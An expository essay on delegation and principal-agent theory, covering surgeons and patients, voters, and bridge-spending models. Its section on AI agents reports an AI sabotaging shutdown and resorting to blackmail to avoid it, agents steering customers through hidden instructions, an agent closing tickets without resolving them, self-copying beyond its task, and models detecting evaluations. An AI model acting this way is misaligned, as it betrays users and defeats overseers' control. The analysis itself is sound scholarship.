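# Delegating decisions under complexity, and whether the people represented can check their agents

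## Principals, agents and what a principal can see

In delegation, one person or group, the *principal*, lets another, the *agent*, decide on its behalf. The agent may be a person, a committee, a firm or an AI system. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, found elements of this relation in nearly every contract, including the one between a state and the people it governs.

A woman with early breast cancer may be able to choose between a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and leaves the breast, and a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. She is the principal and her surgeon is the agent. She signs the consent form, so she has *formal authority*, the right to decide. The surgeon describes the options, and so may have much of the *real authority*, the actual influence over the decision. Once she is under anaesthetic, the surgeon also has *discretion*, a set of choices the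 surgeon may make without asking her, such as how much tissue to take.

*Bias* is the gap between what the agent would choose and what the principal would choose if both knew the same facts. A surgeon who earns more from one operation than another may be biased, and so may a conscientious surgeon who fears a recurrence more than the patient does. A surgeon who departs from the patient's stated wish because of a new scan is not biased if the patient would also have changed her mind on seeing it.

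*Fidelity*, how closely an agent's choices match those the principal would have made, is hard to judge from a record. In a 2023 randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a Decision Aid Plus Standard Care in Surgical Management*, the operation matched the patient's stated preference in 57.9% of the control group, and in 71.3% and 75.3% of two groups that also received a decision aid explaining the options. In the control group, 22.8% of patients were unsure which operation they wanted, so the 42% without a match should not be read as surgeons overruling patients.

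Patients' satisfaction with their say in a decision can also be misleading. *Dissecting autonomy in a resource-constrained setting*, a 2025 qualitative study of women in northern Sri Lanka, found that most of them felt they had enough say in their breast cancer surgery. The researchers concluded that many would have chosen to keep the breast if their medical teams had not given them one-sided warnings. When one woman asked for the smaller operation, her surgeon answered that the cancer had reached her armpit and that her child was still very young. If the researchers are right, these women had formal authority over the decision but little real control.

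The surgeon is *accountable* when a patient, a hospital or a court can demand an explanation and then reward, replace or penalise the surgeon. Accountability is one source of the costs of agency, which Jensen and Meckling (1976) divided into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on binding itself (bonding), and the loss that remains after both. A second opinion is a form of monitoring, and the remaining loss is how much better off the patient would have been with a better decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this scheme to AI agents.

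### Why people hand decisions over

A patient could study oncology, but it would take years. Many patients don't want to make the decision, even when they want the facts. *Shared decision making in surgery*, a 2020 review, describes colorectal cancer patients who wanted to be well informed but to leave the final choice to someone else. Some breast cancer patients wanted guidance because they distrusted their own judgment, though being able to refuse a recommendation still made them feel that the decision was theirs.

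Voters have a different reason. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that most citizens would be irrational to study politics in order to vote well. Let *B* be what a voter would gain from having the better party in office, *p* the chance that one vote decides the election, and *c* the cost of becoming informed. Even if study is certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one, it pays only when

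*pB* > *c*.

If *B* is $10,000 and *p* is one in a million, figures chosen only for illustration, the left side is one cent. The time it takes to read a single article is worth more than that. Staying uninformed for this reason is called *rational ignorance*, and it persists even though nearly everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate. Each citizen receives that gain whether or not she reads anything herself, so each has a reason to leave the reading to others.

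Unlike the voter, the patient makes a decision that settles her own case, so she would get the full benefit of knowing more. Both end up relying on someone else, the patient because she can't learn enough in time and the voter because there is no reason to learn, even when it's possible, as it often is.

Downs made exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. The persuaders and lobbyists matter most here, because they supply everybody else with facts and select the ones that suit them. Governments also don't know what citizens want. In Downs's account, this turns democracy into representative government, because the governing party needs intermediaries to find out. Some people who claim to speak for the public are promoting a policy of their own.

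Ignorant voters may still choose well together. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of a large electorate will almost certainly be right about two options if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The result depends heavily on independence, which is lost when voters share an adviser. The theorem also does not help a voter judge what a legislator did with a long bill between elections.

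### Following instructions or using judgment

Political theorists have long disagreed about what representatives owe their constituents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines a *delegate* as a representative who follows constituents' preferences and a *trustee* as one who follows their own judgment. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, defended the trustee view when he told the voters of Bristol that the man they elected was a member of Parliament, not a member of Bristol.

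Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, traced Burke's view to his belief that interests exist objectively, apart from anyone's opinion of them. On that view, a careful outsider can know what is good for people better than they do. The patient's chance of surviving each operation is an interest of this kind. How much she would mind losing a breast is not, and surgical training will not reveal it. So in a single decision, the surgeon has to be a trustee about her survival and something close to a delegate about how much losing the breast matters to her. Pitkin thought theorists should not try to reconcile the two sides of the paradox in representation.

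The more complex a task is, the more the agent has to act as a trustee, relying on their own judgment. A principal can give instructions only for situations she has foreseen, and she foresees fewer of them when the task is harder. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that American agency law allows for this by requiring an agent to interpret instructions reasonably, infer what the principal wants, and in some circumstances ask. But each question takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save by delegating.

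Checking a delegate is fairly simple. The principal compares the order with the act. To check a trustee she must know what the agent knew at the time and what a good judge would have done with it, and she hired the agent because she lacked that knowledge. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, used physician and patient as his example. The physician's superior knowledge is the basis of the relation, so the patient cannot tell whether the physician was as diligent as possible. (Economists call a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards a *credence good*.)

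Some difficult tasks are easy to check, though. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability separately from complexity among the features of a task. A mathematical proof may be very hard to find, yet a computer can check a formal one, so the principal need not trust whoever found it. Open-ended research offers no such test. The paper also singles out irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade, and tasks where success is a matter of taste. Surgery is hard to verify and impossible to reverse, and what counts as success depends partly on the patient.

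### Four things a principal might see

*Legibility* is how far a principal can find out and understand what the agent chose, what the consequences were, why the agent made that choice, and on whose instructions. A principal who can see one of these often still knows little about the others.

A principal has *transparency on action* when she sees what the agent chose. Arrow distinguished two problems that a principal can face. In *hidden action*, she cannot observe what the agent did, so transparency on action solves the problem. In *hidden information*, the agent acts on an observation she never made, so she can't tell whether the choice was right even if she sees it. For example, a patient may know that she had a mastectomy but not whether her scans showed that she needed one.

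*Transparency on consequences* means she sees how the choice turned out. Because outcomes depend on luck as well as the agent's action, she cannot reliably infer the action from the outcome. A cancer can return after excellent surgery or stay away after poor surgery. Arrow describes the economist Roy Radner's result that a principal who sees a long enough run of outcomes can detect persistent slacking statistically, because good and bad luck average out. A hospital may be able to judge a surgeon this way from hundreds of operations, but a patient sees only the result of her own.

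A patient learns her surgeon's reasons mostly from the surgeon, whose account may be sincere and still leave something out. She may never learn what instructions the surgeon is following, such as a hospital's targets or an insurer's rules, which can narrow the options before the consultation begins.

A principal can see an agent's choice without seeing all of its consequences or the reasons behind it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a platform that offers its customers an AI shopping agent. The agent runs on a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the customer generally never sees, and this one favours certain sellers even when a lower price is available. Suppose a customer asks for a kettle under $60 and gets one for $55, while another shop sells the same kettle for $40. She can see which kettle the agent chose and that it works, but not that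 she paid $15 more than necessary. If she asks for reasons, the agent can truthfully answer that the kettle was within her budget. She would learn more from reading the relevant line of the system prompt than from checking many receipts. Agency law forbids a human agent from profiting secretly in this way, because it gives the whole benefit of the agent's work to the principal.

Whether a principal should want to see everything is a separate question, since transparency has costs as well as benefits.

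### How an AI agent differs from a human one

A surgeon has a licence, an income and a reputation to lose. Arrow noticed that physicians' fees do not depend on results, as agency theory would predict they should, and that professional ethics and reputation serve much of the purpose that such fees might have served. Kolt doubts that these incentives will work on AI agents. A bonus does not motivate a system that was not built to pursue money, and building one that was would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. AI agents also have no inherent dislike of work, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out, so a designer may be able to rule out ordinary shirking. Failures often come from a lack of competence or from the objective itself. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly"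 closes customers' complaints without resolving them.

AI agents may have something to protect, however. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that almost any long-term goal requires money and computing power, so the law could deter AI agents by threatening to take these away. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) takes a step towards an artificial career by modelling an agent whose behaviour responds to the prospect of staying in its post. The paper does not claim that the agent wants anything, and the support for the model comes from a simulation. Equivalents of reputation for AI agents are still mostly proposals.

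A plainer difference is that AI agents can be copied. A surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients, whereas thousands of copies of one AI agent can make the same mistake on the same day. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out in the aggregate, as Condorcet's theorem needs them to. Copying also makes it hard to tell which agent acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. Months later the police arrive, because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised it.

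It can also be unclear whose agent an AI agent is. According to Arbel and colleagues, its aims come from its training, the operator's system prompt, the user's request and its stored memories together, and no one person controls or observes all of these. A developer may, without bad intent, train an agent to refuse requests the developer considers harmful, but *AI Agents and the Law* treats even this as a possible breach of loyalty when it disadvantages the user. Kolt notes that profit-seeking companies build the most advanced agents, and that nothing makes those agents loyal to their users by default. Hospital surgeons also answer to several parties, but those parties did not form the surgeons' characters the way a developer forms an agent's.

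An AI agent's reasons are also hard to discover. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three causes. The agent works from material that its principal has not read. Its behaviour depends on numerical parameters that almost nobody can interpret, even with access to them. It also reveals its step-by-step reasoning selectively or not at all, so the explanation it offers is typically composed after the fact. A surgeon's reasons cannot be read from their neurons either. Software, unlike a surgeon, can keep a complete log of its actions, but the principal still has to infer the reasons for them.

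### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. They explain well why an arrangement exists but predict its details poorly. Arrow's example was sharecropping, where a tenant farmer pays the landlord a share of the crop. Theory explains why such contracts exist, but it implies that the shares should vary with soil and weather. In practice, custom keeps them much the same from farm to farm.

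Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter decides who delegates and what each person sees, but the stakes are usually small and the relationships last an hour. Records of doctors, brokers and legislators at work cover decisions with real stakes, but people and their agents choose each other, so a difference in results may reflect who chose whom. A randomised trial in a clinic, like the one on breast surgery, avoids that problem, though few professions permit such trials.

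Experiments on AI agents are cheap to repeat in large numbers. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that experimenters could also set realistic stakes at no cost, because the agents could not tell a laboratory from the real world. That advantage has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues cite work in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated, and a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently elsewhere. Results are also specific to the model tested, and companies replace their models often.

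An audit puts an agent in a situation where the auditor already knows what a loyal agent would do. It can show that a failure happens and how often under those conditions, but not how often users encounter it. Only records of deployed agents provide direct evidence of that, and they contain only what somebody thought to log or noticed going wrong. If a shopping agent steered every customer to a favoured seller, its records would be full of completed purchases, and the steering could go unnoticed.

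## Formal models of when to hand over a decision

Suppose a mayor must decide how much to spend on repairing an old bridge. The right amount is between nothing and $1 million, and as far as she knows, every amount in that range is equally likely. The city engineer has inspected the bridge and knows the right amount. Whatever it is, he wants to spend $200,000 more, because he would be blamed for a collapse and she for the bill.

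In units of $1 million, the right policy *θ* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the engineer's bias *b* is 0.2. If the city spends *y*, the mayor's loss is (*y* − *θ*)² and the engineer's is (*y* − *θ* − *b*)², so doubling the distance from the spending each prefers quadruples that person's loss. The mayor can't pay the engineer to share her preferences, so she can only choose who decides and within what limits. Economists call this the *uniform-quadratic model* and have used it since Bengt Holmström's 1977 work on delegation, partly because it is simple enough to solve by hand.

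### Four ways to decide about the bridge

If the mayor decides alone, her best choice is to spend 0.5. Her expected loss is then the variance of *θ*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could also ask the engineer for a figure she can't verify. If she took it at face value, he would add 0.2 to the truth. If she expected that and subtracted 0.2, he would add 0.4, and so on, so she can't believe any exact figure. Economists call such advice *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.2 there can be at most two intervals, so the engineer can say only "minor repairs" or "major repairs".

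Let *a* be the boundary between them. A mayor who hears "minor" spends the midpoint of the lower interval, *a*/2, and one who hears "major" spends (1 + *a*)/2. When the right amount is exactly *a*, the engineer must be indifferent between the two messages, so the amount he wants, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two sums:

*a* + *b* = ½[*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b* = 0.1.

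An interval of length *L* adds *L*³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.061. The advice helps only a little, since the engineer says "major repairs" nine times out of ten.

If she hands the decision over completely, the engineer always spends 0.2 too much, and her loss is 0.2² = 0.040.

She can also hand it over with a spending cap. Holmström's solution sets the cap at the amount she would choose herself if she knew only that the engineer had reached it. With a cap of 0.8, he reaches it whenever the right amount is 0.6 or more, and the average right amount in those cases is 0.8. Below 0.6 he overspends by 0.2 as before, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024. Above 0.6 he spends 0.8, sometimes too much and sometimes too little, which contributes 0.005. The total is 0.029.

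The mayor's losses change when the right amount could be anything up to $2 million and the engineer's bias stays the same:

| Arrangement | Right amount between 0 and 1 | Right amount between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor decides alone | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Mayor decides on the engineer's advice | 0.061 | 0.123 |
| Engineer decides | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Engineer decides under the best cap | 0.029 | 0.035 |

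Doubling the range quadruples the loss from deciding alone and doubles the loss from relying on advice. The loss from full delegation doesn't change, because the engineer's error always equals his bias. The best cap rises to 1.8 and binds less often. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over consulting him, provided their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

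In the bridge example, the mayor does better by delegating than by taking advice whenever the advice conveys any information. The loss from delegating is *b*². The loss from advice is *b*² + 1/48 with two possible messages, and it also exceeds *b*² with more messages. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the engineer can convey nothing, and once it passes 0.29, the mayor does better deciding alone than letting the engineer decide.

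Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. He also found cases where she should delegate to an intermediary. If a deputy with a bias of 0.15 listened to the engineer and then decided, the mayor's loss would be about 0.038, slightly less than if the engineer decided freely. The deputy's preferences are close enough to the engineer's that he gets fairly precise advice, and his decision is a little closer to what the mayor wants.

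### How much discretion to give

The best cap in this model is 1 − *b*, so discretion shrinks steadily as the bias grows:

| Bias | Best cap | Loss on advice | Loss with a free hand | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The drawback of a cap is that it stops the engineer from spending enough on a bridge that really is in terrible condition. When his bias is small, he rarely overspends by enough to justify a low cap, so the mayor can set it high. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, which is what she would have spent without him, so she gains nothing by delegating. At any smaller bias, delegating with the best cap is better than deciding alone, even where delegating without a cap would be worse.

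Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, calls this the Ally Principle and pairs it with an Uncertainty Principle, under which a better-informed agent should also get more freedom. Holmström established both principles assuming that the principal allows a single unbroken range of choices. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that such a range is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

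Legislatures use limits of this kind. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let American presidents change tariffs in trade negotiations, within bounds set by Congress. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the theory to the act and its successors and gives general conditions under which a cap is optimal. Congress may still have chosen a cap for reasons other than those in the theory.

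### Uncertainty is not the same as complexity

The mayor knows very little about her bridge, but the problem is not complex. If she sees the engineer choose 0.7, she can subtract his bias of 0.2 and infer that the right amount is 0.5. She then knows as much as he does and will want to overrule him. If he expects this, he won't reveal the right amount, and they are back to cheap talk. So the low losses from delegation depend on her promising not to overrule him and keeping that promise.

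A mayor who can't promise that much may still be able to limit her own options. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies a principal who can commit only to ruling out some decisions before she hears the agent's report. Suppose the city council approves two repair packages, costing 0.29 and 0.71. The engineer will report "minor" if the right amount is below 0.3 and "major" otherwise. When he reports "minor", the mayor would like to spend 0.15, but the nearest approved amount is 0.29. Her expected loss is 0.039, which is marginally better than if she let the engineer decide freely, but much worse than if she could commit to a cap. Both packages are skewed towards what the engineer wants, which makes his reports more informative, as Kolotilin and colleagues found in general.

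Steven Callander's *A Theory of Policy Expertise* (2008) models problems where one answer reveals little about the others. It represents the outcomes of neighbouring policies as a Brownian motion, a continuous form of random walk. The effect of a small change in policy is fairly predictable, but larger changes are less so. For example, someone who has seen the result of one traffic scheme cannot work out the results of all the others.

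Suppose the engineer picks a traffic scheme whose outcome is 0.2 away from the mayor's ideal. Extending the scheme by a distance *d* would move the outcome towards her ideal by *d* on average, but it would also add variance *vd*, where *v* measures how unpredictable the policy area is. Her expected loss is then

(0.2 − *d*)² + *vd*.

If *v* is zero, as in the bridge problem, she moves the full 0.2 and loses nothing. If *v* is 0.1, she moves 0.15 and her loss is 0.0175. Once *v* reaches 0.4, twice the engineer's bias, the added risk of any change outweighs the gain, so she leaves his scheme alone even though she has promised nothing. Complexity can therefore substitute for a commitment, and a legislature can credibly leave complex matters to experts whom it would overrule on simple ones. Callander's *Searching for Good Policies* (2011) uses the same model to explain why governments that proceed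 by trial and error often stop at a result that is merely tolerable.

The engineer's knowledge is more valuable to the mayor when uncertainty is greater, meaning that the range of possible right amounts is wider. Greater complexity, a higher *v*, deters her from changing his decision even when she can see both the decision and its outcome. She knows the outcome is 0.2 from her ideal, but she can't tell which change would close the gap.

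Complexity also makes instructions long. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997) treats a contract as a list of "if…, then…" statements and assumes that nobody can write more than a limited number of them. In the model, a principal needs work from two agents who each know their own costs. Under central control, both agents report to her, and the contract states what each must do for every combination of reports. If each agent can send ten reports, the contract needs a hundred clauses, and the reports are still less detailed than what the agents know. Alternatively, she can contract with one agent, who acts as a manager and contracts with the other.

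The manager can act on everything he knows about his own costs, including what would not fit in a report. But to keep the price down, he also tends to buy too little from his subordinate. Melumad and colleagues proved that the gain in flexibility outweighs this loss of control for any limit on the number of clauses in the contract. Without a limit, the result no longer holds, because a central planner can then do at least as well as any decentralised arrangement.

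The proof assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, that the manager and subordinate do not collude, and, most importantly, that the principal can monitor the manager's own contribution. In an example where she sees only the team's total output, central control can do better than delegation. The case for delegating because instructions are too long therefore depends partly on being able to check the delegate. It also depends on the problem being hard to summarize, since a one-sentence contract can sometimes cover infinitely many cases, as the mayor's cap does.

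### Formal authority without knowledge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the principal and the agent both start out ignorant, unlike the engineer in the bridge problem, and both can work to learn more. They face many possible projects, some of them disastrous, so neither would choose one at random. A mayor who has learned nothing will therefore approve whatever an informed engineer recommends. She then has formal authority and he has real authority. If she learns the facts with probability *P* and he does with probability *A*, he has real authority with probability (1 − *P*)*A*.

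Giving the engineer formal authority as well makes him work harder to learn the facts. Suppose the mayor learns them half the time, and the engineer gets 1 from his favourite project and 0.4 from hers. If she has the final word, his knowledge matters only when she has none, so learning is worth 0.5 to him. If he has the final word, learning gets him 1 instead of the 0.2 he could expect from relying on her, so it is worth 0.8. If the effort needed to learn the facts with probability *A* lowers his payoff by *A*²/2, he chooses a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

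Whether she gains from delegating depends on how much she likes his favourite project. If her own favourite is worth 1 to her and his is worth *α*, keeping authority gives her 0.5 + 0.25*α* and delegating gives her 0.1 + 0.8*α*, so delegating is better for her when *α* is above about 0.73. These figures hold her effort fixed, but in the full model it also changes. Aghion and Tirole noted that an overloaded principal interferes less, and so gets more initiative from her subordinates. As problems become harder for her to study, *P* falls and real authority passes to the agent without anyone deciding this.

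When the agent has to investigate before choosing, a simple cap may no longer be the best limit. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) analysed a biased agent whose investigation may fail, leaving him as ignorant as the principal. For small biases, the best rule combines a cap with a gap, a range of forbidden choices around the one he would make if he knew nothing. An engineer who hasn't inspected the bridge can't settle for a middling figure, so he has more reason to inspect it. Semenov found similar gaps where the agent can't control whether he is informed, because a gap pushes an uninformed agent towards what the principal would prefer. His example is a judge who must either acquit or choose from a range of sentences, and can't pick anything in between.

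Ball and Gao also found an exception to the Ally Principle: for a range of investigation costs, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. When the inspection fails, an unbiased engineer would guess 0.5, the same as the mayor, so forbidding that guess hurts her. A biased engineer would guess a little higher, and forbidding that guess hurts the mayor less.

A president can also benefit from appointing a minister who disagrees with her about the facts. In an example from *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), the minister chooses between two policies, and everyone gets 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. A minister who is 90% sure which policy is right gains only 0.1 by investigating, while one who thinks both equally likely to be right gains 0.5. If the effort of investigating lowers the minister's payoff by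 0.3, only the undecided one will do it, so a president who is 90% sure herself should not appoint someone who agrees with her. In the paper's fuller model, where ministers also choose what to investigate, she should pick someone who leans the same way as she does but less strongly.

### Accepting or rejecting what the agent brings

Principals often can't list the options in advance. The engineer might look at ten bridge designs and show the mayor only one. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that the mayor can still secure at least half the value she would have expected from searching through the same ten herself. To do this, she announces a minimum quality and rejects any design below it. The guarantee holds however far the engineer's interests are from hers.

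The minimum that achieves this is the median value of the best design among the ten, so there is an even chance that at least one design passes (ignoring ties). When one does, she gets at least the minimum. The engineer's preferences can hurt her only when several designs pass. But for any given design, there is at least an even chance that none of the other nine passes, and then he has to bring her that design if it passes. She therefore gets, on average, at least half of the value the designs have above the minimum. Kleinberg and Kleinberg adapted this argument from the theory of gamblers who must accept or refuse a series of prizes as they arrive. When the two parties' valuations are independent (and vary continuously), the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%.

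These are worst-case figures, and ordinary cases can be much better. If the value of each design to the mayor is uniform between 0 and 1, the best of ten is worth 0.91 on average. If the engineer's tastes are unrelated to hers, she gets an average of 0.5 with no minimum and 0.83 with a minimum of 0.72. Even if his tastes were exactly opposed to hers, so that he always brought the worst design she would accept, she would get 0.77 with that minimum.

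To set the minimum, she needs to know how many designs the engineer examined and how good designs usually are, but not what he wants. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, point out that if she doesn't know the distribution of values, no rule for a single agent can guarantee her any fixed fraction. Rival agents improve her position, because only the one whose proposal she accepts gets anything.

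The most demanding requirement is that the principal can recognise a good design. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) drops it. In its model, the principal can permit or forbid options but can't verify their value. In one example, each of *n* options is worth almost 1 with probability 1/*n* and otherwise nothing, and the agent has a fixed ranking of the options that outweighs any difference in value. With ten options, the principal would expect about 0.65 if she could see the values. But the agent picks his favourite from any menu she offers, so she expects only about 0.1.

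Simple rules still do well relative to what is possible in those conditions. If the options' values are independent, the principal can forbid every option towards which the agent's bias exceeds some limit, and get at least a third of what the best possible menu would give her. A budget for new equipment works this way, since the operator who picks the machine doesn't pay for it. Unlike the minimum-quality rule, this rule requires her to know how biased the agent is towards each option. A middle course is to pay to inspect proposals. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, inspection makes it possible in some conditions to guarantee her a constant fraction of what the best rule could achieve, but never a constant fraction of what she would get if she saw everything.

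A patient choosing a surgeon is much more like the principal who can't verify values than the mayor with her minimum. The patient can refuse a proposed operation, but she can't tell whether it is a good one, so the result that protects a principal from a completely opposed agent doesn't protect her.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

Each model so far concerns one kind of decision. Philosophers have asked what it would take to hand over all of them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, set aside differences in values and considered only beliefs. They say that a principal *values* an expert if, for any decision whatever, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's opinions settle it as by choosing for herself. She *totally trusts* the expert if, for any quantity *X* and any number *t*, learning that the expert's estimate of *X* is at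 least *t* would bring her own estimate to at least *t*:

E[*X* | expert's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

They prove that a principal values an expert exactly when she totally trusts that expert. To see why valuing the expert requires total trust, suppose that trust fails, so that when the expert estimates a gamble to be worth at least $10, the principal estimates it to be worth only $9. Given a choice between the gamble and a certain payment of just under $10, the expert would take the gamble in exactly those cases where the principal expects it to be worth $9. The principal would therefore rather take the payment every time than let the expert choose.

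*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with two possible states of the world, *a* and *b*, which the principal thinks are equally likely. If the state is *a*, the agent will be 80% confident of *a*, and if it is *b*, the agent will be 90% confident of *b*. Whoever makes the decision can bet on either state, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The principal values both bets at 0. In state *a*, the agent values a bet on *a* at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a bet on *b* at −0.6, so it bets on *a*. In state *b*, it values a bet on *b* at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it bets on *b*. The agent is never certain but always bets correctly, so delegating is worth 1 to the principal.

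This reverses when the adviser has the wrong kind of expertise. Dorst and colleagues describe an adviser who is 80% confident of *b* when the state is *a*, and of *a* when the state is *b*. Delegating the bet to that adviser is worth −1.

Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values also differ from the principal's. Suppose the agent in their example gets a commission worth 0.5 for every bet on *a*. In state *b*, a bet on *a* is now worth −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 to the agent, still less than the 0.8 from betting on *b*. The agent therefore still bets correctly, and the commission does not harm the principal.

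Suppose the choice is instead between no bet and a bet on *a* that wins 0.1 or loses 0.3. The principal would decline on her own, because the bet is worth −0.1 to her. The agent would accept in both states to earn the commission. The agent's bias was harmless in the earlier decision but makes delegation a mistake here, and a principal who delegates every decision will face both kinds of decision.

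Herrmann and colleagues' theorem generalizes this. If the range of possible decisions is rich enough, the principal should be willing to delegate all of them only if the agent is close to perfectly aligned with her. Specifically, the agent must share any strict preference between two courses of action that she would have if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants.

Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less. In another of their examples, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. The forecaster will say either 60% or 40%, and she believes the forecaster is so overcautious that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. She should let the forecaster decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price. But if the bet cost 0.9 for a payout of 1, a forecaster who said 60% would refuse it, while she would take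 it if she knew the forecast. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that in such cases she would do even better to hear the forecast and decide for herself. She can do that only if she has time to listen to each forecast, and people often delegate because they lack the time.

An agent may also have options the principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call *reach*. They imagine two people with identical beliefs and values who open boxes when the expected contents are worth having. One can open three boxes, worth on average 2, 0 and −1.67. The other can also open two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Both leave the bad box shut, so the first person averages 0.67 per available box and the second 1.9. The first could therefore pay a fee of up to about 1.2 per box and still gain by delegating. The fee is a conflict of interest, but the agent's reach outweighs it. Reach can also make delegation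 worse if the options only the agent has are bad.

### When the principal does not know the bias

The mayor set her cap at 0.8 because she knew the engineer's bias was exactly 0.2. Herrmann and colleagues object that the classic models assume such knowledge, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems. This assumption is often unrealistic for people too.

In the bridge model, the mayor's loss depends heavily on how well she knows the engineer's bias. Suppose the bias is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. It still averages 0.2, but the loss from letting him decide freely is the average of the squared biases, (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.080. That is twice the earlier figure and only slightly less than the loss from deciding alone. The best single cap falls from 0.8 to about 0.72, and the loss under it rises from 0.029 to 0.044. If the bias is 0.4 but the mayor believes it is 0.2 and sets her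 cap at 0.8, her loss is 0.088, which is more than if she had decided alone.

She might try to learn each engineer's bias by offering a choice of terms and seeing which they pick. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, showed that this doesn't help her if her utility is sufficiently concave, meaning that large errors hurt her disproportionately. Her best contract is then a single cap for everybody, whatever the distribution of biases. So she can still benefit from delegating without knowing an engineer's bias, though less than if she knew it, as long as she has a fair idea of how large biases tend to be.

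The principal also needs to know what the options are. In Auster and Pavoni's *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, the agent knows of feasible actions the principal has never thought of, and under some conditions he does best not to tell her about them. A mayor who has never heard of a cheaper way to strengthen a bridge can't put it on her list of options. None of these models includes the satisfaction of being in charge, which experiments suggest people will pay for.

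The principal might learn her agent's bias from experience. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a principal who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, sometimes delegates it, and keeps a running average of how each approach turns out. In their simulations, a standard learning rule settled on the better approach as long as results did not vary too much between rounds. They add that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high. It also requires her to see how well she did after every round. With a credence good she doesn't, so repeating the decision would not help her learn her agent's bias.

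## Formal models of what a principal should see

In the standard model of pay for effort, knowing more about her agent can't hurt a principal, because she can ignore information she doesn't need. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who can't watch her agent work and therefore pays him by results. In his example, the harder a repairman works, the longer a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed fee for an agreed amount of work, and with Holmström's numbers the machine would run for an average of 1 unit of time. If she can see only how long the machine runs, a fixed fee gives him no reason to work. She has to make his pay depend on the running time, which is partly luck, and he dislikes risk. Under the best compromise, he works half as hard and the machine runs half as long on average.

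The machine might also fail because of a part that he doesn't service. An owner who can find out which part failed should pay him more for the same running time if the part wasn't one of his. Holmström proved that both parties can gain from an extra signal exactly when it is *informative*, meaning that it provides some information about the agent's effort beyond what the result reveals. The signal can be very noisy, so even casual supervision qualifies. To save money, the owner can investigate only early breakdowns, or a random sample of them.

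According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider the informativeness principle the most robust result about hidden effort. But the result assumes that the signal costs nothing and that the principal can write any contract she likes, and it doesn't measure how much a signal is worth. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described moving from models of performance pay to a broader view in which employees have several tasks and firms also use incentives other than money.

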